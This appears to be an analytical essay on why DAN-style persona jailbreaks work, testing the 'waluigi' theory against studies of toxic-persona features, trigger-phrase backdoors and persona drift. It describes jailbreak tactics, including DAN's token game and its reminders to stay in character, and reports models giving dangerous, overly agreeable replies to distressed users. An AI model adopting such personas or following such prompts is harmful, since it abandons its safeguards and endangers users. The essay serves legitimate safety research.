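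The second score may be less impressive than it looks. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI say they took 15,000 jailbreak prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, but Shen and colleagues counted only 1,405 jailbreaks among their 15,140 prompts. Unless Wang and colleagues used an expanded version or repeated many prompts, most of the prompts they used were probably ordinary ones, which should be easier to tell apart from a DAN prompt. The test also measured only the feature's response to the prompts. It didn't check whether each jailbreak succeeded or whether turning the feature down would have stopped it.

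Even so, the result is a problem for a pure genre account. Wang and colleagues' examples of jailbreaks without a persona include requests for harmful advice within a work of fiction. If only fiction mattered, it is not obvious why a feature associated with toxic characters would respond so much more strongly to persona prompts.

It also gives some support to the familiar-villain account, because the researchers built their set of features from the GPT-4o base model. The toxic persona feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in that model's pre-training text. GPT-4o therefore had some representation of such characters before OpenAI trained it as an assistant. Wang and colleagues suggest that bad training amplifies such a persona because it makes the bad answers easier to predict. Their finding that turning the feature up in the original model improved its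 predictions of the incorrect advice supports this.

This isn't decisive against Nardo. Features built from the base model are good for finding what that model already contained, but they could easily miss a persona that RLHF created. The base model may also have been trained on a lot of text about ChatGPT and DAN, because OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. DAN was probably a stock character in its own right by the time the researchers rewarded o3-mini for bad advice. When they did, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned other personas, including DAN by name.

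Two further results count against the idea that the toxic persona is an inversion of the assistant. Amplifying the persona led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, whereas a full reversal of a truthful assistant should have produced both. Training on bad advice also misaligned "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. With ordinary fine-tuning, the effect was about as large as in the safety-trained models, and with reinforcement learning it was larger. If refusal training created the toxic persona, one would expect the helpful-only models to be harder to misalign. They had still been trained as helpful assistants, though, so this result doesn't rule out an opposite created by that training.

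### When researchers install the evil character

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, argue that fine-tuning can give a model a lasting character, which a suitable prompt then activates. To test this, they fine-tuned copies of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on malicious answers to everyday questions. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models 100 harmful requests in prompts written to appeal to an evil character. A reply counted only if it contained usable harmful instructions.

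The prompts succeeded 1% of the time on the original Llama and 0% on the original Qwen. After the evil fine-tuning, the rates rose to 76% and 81%. Internal activity also moved further in an "evil" direction during successful jailbreaks than during failed direct requests, although Su and colleagues call this evidence correlational.

The researchers also trained models to be malicious only when a trigger phrase appeared. Without the trigger, these models refused at least 95% of harmful requests. With the trigger and an evil-persona prompt, Llama complied 89% of the time and Qwen 95%. This resembles the hidden waluigi in Nardo's essay, which passes for the luigi until something triggers it. But the researchers trained this behaviour in with 500 malicious examples, whereas Nardo claims that training toward *good* behaviour is enough to produce a waluigi.

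The unmodified models are the better comparison for ChatGPT, and the evil persona was almost impossible to elicit from them. This is some evidence against the idea that a well-trained assistant has an opposite that is easy to elicit. However, the prompts were not DAN prompts, and both models were released after developers had seen many persona jailbreaks.

The character didn't need to be the assistant's opposite either. Su and colleagues also fine-tuned models to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them excessively. Prompts that appealed to this character succeeded 56% of the time on Llama and 45% on Qwen, compared with 0% before fine-tuning.

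Nardo was probably right that some jailbreaks work by changing which character the model is writing. The toxic persona feature responds to prompts like DAN, and Su and colleagues' results suggest that a prompt works much better when the model already has a matching character. Competing objectives may still be part of the explanation, since a model has to follow the user's instructions to some extent before it adopts a persona.

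None of these experiments tests whether training the assistant created DAN as its opposite. A direct test would train two copies of one base model with the same refusal rules, making one a polite assistant and the other a gruff one. Researchers would then give both the same prompt to break free of those rules, without describing the new character's manners. If Nardo is right, the polite assistant should become rude and the gruff one courteous. If DAN is a stock villain, both should produce much the same rebel.

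## Does a model that becomes DAN stay DAN?

Wherever DAN came from, it might have been hard to get rid of. Nardo thought this was true of waluigis in general and called them "attractor states", a term for states that a system tends to enter and not leave.

### The asymmetry between polite and rude

In Nardo's mixture of personas, a waluigi can write polite lines, because imitating the luigi is part of its character, but a luigi never writes rude ones. A single rude line therefore reduces the luigi's weight to zero permanently, while a polite line lowers the waluigi's weight without eliminating it. Nardo concluded that conversations can move from luigi to waluigi but not back.

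Nardo's evidence came from Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In a collection of its bad behaviour from early 2023, the chatbot often turned rude or rebellious, and Nardo never saw it turn polite again. In one example, a question about showings of the film *Avatar* became a quarrel.

Aaron Scher, who commented on the essay, thought the Bing examples were mixed. Sometimes Bing went back to saying it couldn't discuss a topic, though not always immediately, and the user had to coax the other persona out again. Scher also pointed out that the user in the *Avatar* conversation never tried to steer Bing back to being helpful. There is also a selection problem, because people share screenshots of a chatbot's worst behavior and have little reason to post its return to normal.

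### A toy model with two letters

Two other commenters, leogao and Vivek Hebbar, objected to the mathematics. Suppose a luigi always writes the letter A, a waluigi writes A or B equally often, and each starts with a probability of 50%. The luigi is certain to write ten A's in a row, while the waluigi has a 1/1024 chance of doing so. After ten A's, the waluigi's probability has therefore fallen from 50% to 1/1025.

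A single B would still eliminate the luigi, as Nardo said. But each A makes a B less likely, and the chance that one ever appears is 50%, the same as the waluigi's starting probability. The first letter shows why. It is an A three times in four, which lowers the waluigi's probability to 1/3, and a B one time in four, which raises it to 1. A B changes the probability more than an A does, but it comes less often, so the average is still 1/2.

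Tom Shlomi and Abram Demski found a way to rescue part of the argument, which relies on the context window, the stretch of recent text that a model can take into account. If the window holds only ten letters, the model forgets the eleventh-last A, and the waluigi's probability can never fall below 1/1025. The chance that the next letter is a B then stays at 1/2050, so a B will certainly appear sooner or later. The wait depends heavily on the length of the window and on how often the waluigi gives itself away:

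| Window | Waluigi writes B | Waluigi's probability when the window is all A's | Average wait for a B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 letters | 1 time in 2 | 1/1025 | 2,050 letters |
| 100 letters | 1 time in 2 | about 1 in 10³⁰ | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ letters |
| 1,000 letters | 1 time in 1,000 | about 27% | about 3,700 letters |

Each wait starts when the window is full of A's. The wait in the second row is effectively infinite. The third row is more worrying, because a waluigi that rarely outputs anything but A is so similar to a luigi that even 1,000 A's are only weak evidence against the waluigi.

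The repair also works only if the waluigi stays revealed. If it instead kept writing A and B equally often after its first B, it would eventually write ten A's in a row, the last B would drop out of the ten-letter window, and the luigi would be back. This would take 2,046 letters on average, so the model would spend about half its time in each condition. Forgetting makes changes of persona inevitable in this model in both directions, and the movement is one-way only because of the assumption about how a revealed waluigi behaves.

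Nardo accepted much of the criticism, calling the original argument "sloppy" and saying that the transitions "aren't inevitable". Nardo also conceded that "attractor" may be the wrong word.

### The Markov-chain version

Nardo developed the forgetting argument in a later post, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*. The post treats a chatbot as a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current one. The state is the text in the context window. At each step the model adds a token to the end and the oldest token drops off the front.

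The post's toy waluigi model has a friendly token and an unfriendly one. The luigi writes only the friendly token. The waluigi writes either until an unfriendly token appears in the context window, and then it writes only unfriendly ones. Whatever the starting text, the window eventually fills with unfriendly tokens and stays that way. This is correct, but the rule for the waluigi guarantees it. Nardo also clarified that waluigis are neither the only states of this kind nor the most likely ones. A model can get stuck repeating "the dog and the dog and" in much the same way.

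A commenter objected that a real language model gives every token some probability, so a waluigi can always switch back to a luigi. Nardo replied that the waluigi states would be exactly absorbing at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. But temperature zero also seems to prevent the model from becoming a waluigi in the first place. In the two-letter example, A is the more probable letter at the start and at every later step, so the model would write A forever.

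Another commenter questioned whether the oldest text has to drop out of the context window, since a developer can keep an opening instruction in place and delete from the middle. If the model always behaves as a luigi while a certain token is in the window, and the developer pins that token to the front, the luigi is stable. The commenter assumed that ChatGPT worked this way, because otherwise DAN's users would have discovered that they could remove ChatGPT's hidden instructions by filling the window.

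Forgetting seems unlikely to explain DAN, because users got DAN to appear in the first few messages, long before the model had to drop any text. If a longer chat did start to lose its oldest text, the DAN prompt would be among the first text dropped.

### What happened after the first forbidden answer

In the comments, MadHatter, Scher and Quintin Pope reported trying the essay's own jailbreak, which uses a rebel character. Each said they got one forbidden answer from ChatGPT before it returned to its usual assistant persona. Scher said that this wasn't a rigorous test. But Nardo had designed the prompt to bring out a waluigi, and according to the attractor argument, the first forbidden answer should have eliminated the luigi.

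One of Nardo's two replies was that RLHF had trained ChatGPT to detect improper questions and break character, so a user might have to reword the prompt to avoid triggering this. Scher asked whether anyone had found circuits in the network that do this. If they exist, they are a reason to expect that a jailbroken ChatGPT will not stay jailbroken.

The other reply was to ask how Scher knew that the later refusal came from a luigi and not from a waluigi that had gone back to pretending. Scher was about 90% confident that it didn't come from a waluigi, partly because being a luigi is simpler than imitating one and partly because nearly everything ChatGPT wrote was consistent with the helpful assistant character.

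Nardo's second reply is difficult to reconcile with the Sydney evidence. Nardo had argued that Bing's failure to become polite again was to be expected if waluigis were attractors. But if a waluigi can also give a polite reply after a rude one, a return to politeness would have fitted the theory equally well, so its absence is not evidence for the theory.

Researchers could test this reply by taking a conversation in which the chatbot gave a forbidden answer and then refused the next request, and making a copy with a refusal in place of the forbidden answer. They would then continue both conversations with the same messages. If the original contains a hidden waluigi, the chatbot should misbehave more often in it than in the copy. If it behaves equally well in both over many long continuations, the hidden waluigi makes no difference to anything the model writes. More misbehaviour in the original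 would be less conclusive, because a model may also repeat bad behaviour just from having an example of it in the conversation.

### Why DAN needed reminders

The DAN prompts suggest that their writers didn't expect the persona to last. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) reproduces a version in which the user promises to remind the chatbot whenever it slips out of the role, and tells it to correct itself when this happens. The same prompt asks for two answers to every message, one from ordinary ChatGPT and one from DAN, so a model that follows it also keeps writing as the assistant.

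Users had found that ChatGPT dropped the role easily. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* reports that certain words in a prompt, such as "inappropriate", made it break character, and that successive versions used harsher and more controlling language. The token game in DAN 5.0 was another attempt to keep ChatGPT in character. It lost four tokens for each lapse, Kotaku reported, so the game allowed eight lapses before a fatal ninth.

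Some of this may have been superstition, since prompt writers often keep a line without checking whether it does anything. But users worked to keep DAN in character, and if DAN had been an attractor, they should instead have had trouble getting rid of it.

### How firmly the assistant holds

Pope drew the opposite conclusion from Nardo, that RLHF makes the *assistant* the strong attractor. In 2023, both conclusions were based on much the same handful of chats. Researchers have since measured what happens to personas over longer conversations. Their results support Pope's view more than Nardo's, though in some conversations the assistant persona is less stable than "strong attractor" suggests.

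In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. For each model, they then drew a line from its average activity across these roles to its activity as the default assistant. A model's position on this line, the Assistant Axis, gives a rough measure of how much it is acting as the assistant at any moment.

The researchers used other AI models to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. In conversations about coding and writing, all three models stayed close to the assistant persona. They moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, whichever model simulated the user, even though the simulated users weren't trying to jailbreak them. Emotional disclosures and requests to reflect on the model's own nature tended to cause drift, while technical questions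 and well-defined tasks tended to keep the models close to the assistant persona.

In separate case studies, the drift led to dangerous replies. Qwen 3 32B told a user they were not losing touch with reality, despite their family's concern, and Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. These replies don't resemble a waluigi in Nardo's sense, because the models had become too agreeable and too attached to the user, whereas the assistant's opposite should have been cold or hostile. When the researchers artificially pushed the models' internal activity far from the assistant persona, the models often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

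The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. If the model were caught in an attractor, its previous position should matter a great deal. But the analysis doesn't isolate the effect of that position, and a user's latest message usually reflects what the model has just written.

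Lu and colleagues' closest equivalent to a DAN conversation began with a message telling Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information. Qwen moved away from the assistant persona and answered several unethical requests. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, and ordinary requests for explanations brought it back. Once back in the assistant's normal range, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. Lu and colleagues describe this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor".

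The case also counts somewhat against Nardo's suggestion that a later refusal might come from a waluigi pretending to be the assistant, because the internal measure had moved back toward the assistant before the model refused. Nobody had this kind of evidence in 2023, though a single axis can't rule out a very good imitation.

A persona can outlast the message that introduced it. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then followed with a harmful request. The further the model's first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often it complied with the harmful request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. This experiment shows persistence over one turn, which is enough to make a jailbreak useful.

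Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues found a different pattern over a hundred turns in *Persistent Personas?* (2025). They assigned seven models eight fictional characters, including the murderous computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and tested them at ten points in the dialogues. The models played their characters less and less faithfully, and their measured personality traits moved toward those of the same model with no character assigned. This drift was greatest when the user asked for help with ordinary tasks. Playing a character at first made the models more willing to answer harmful questions, but they refused more of these as the dialogues went on, approaching the refusal rate of the model without a character.

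None of the dialogues filled its model's context window, so the instruction to play the character was there throughout, yet the characters still faded. This is a problem for even the repaired form of the attractor claim, because Shlomi and Demski's argument relies on forgetting to produce a change of persona, and here the persona shifted toward the assistant without any forgetting. However, the characters were not designed as jailbreaks, and a user who actively encourages a persona might keep it going longer.

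*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines what happens when the instruction does disappear. The study began with an accident involving "Paul", a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automated check-ins, the agent started referring to Paul as somebody else. The software had sent the description of Paul only at the start of the session, so on later turns the model still had the whole conversation in which it had been Paul, but not the instruction to be Paul.

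The Paul persona never failed in 46 tests with the instruction present on every turn. Without the instruction, at least one sign of failure appeared in 37 of 40 sessions, and a single automated check-in was enough to cause one. Even without the instruction, the persona survived all 20 tests in which the preceding exchange was a conversation with a person and showed much of Paul's character. With neither the instruction nor such a conversation, Paul tended to give way to Claude. The software's own instructions were still in place, so they may have contributed to this shift along with the model's training.

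Nardo was right that ordinary-looking behaviour can conceal a change of persona. Some of the agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them, but when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these who was speaking, only one still answered as Paul. However, the identity behind the normal behaviour was the default assistant, whereas Nardo's reply to Scher requires it to be the jailbroken character.

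### Training on steady assistants

If conversations collapse into waluigis because the training text contains many characters who turn out to be villains, training on different text should make this less common. One commenter on Nardo's essay predicted that training on many conversations in which the assistant behaves consistently would mostly remove the collapse.

The two-letter model supports the word "mostly". Suppose such training lowers the waluigi's starting probability from 50% to 1%. With a ten-letter window, the average wait for a B rises from 2,050 letters to about 200,000. The waluigi still appears eventually, but few conversations would last long enough to reach it. Training could also teach a language model that an assistant who has been polite for fifty turns will be polite on the next, which would lengthen the wait further.

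Tice and colleagues' results with text about well-behaved AIs also fit the prediction, but their experiments tested single decisions, not long conversations. Lu and colleagues' results suggest a better test. Their models held steady when asked about code but drifted when a user was distressed or wanted to discuss the model's inner life. If the prediction is right, adding long conversations of the last two kinds to the training data, with an assistant who stays steady throughout, should remove most of the drift.
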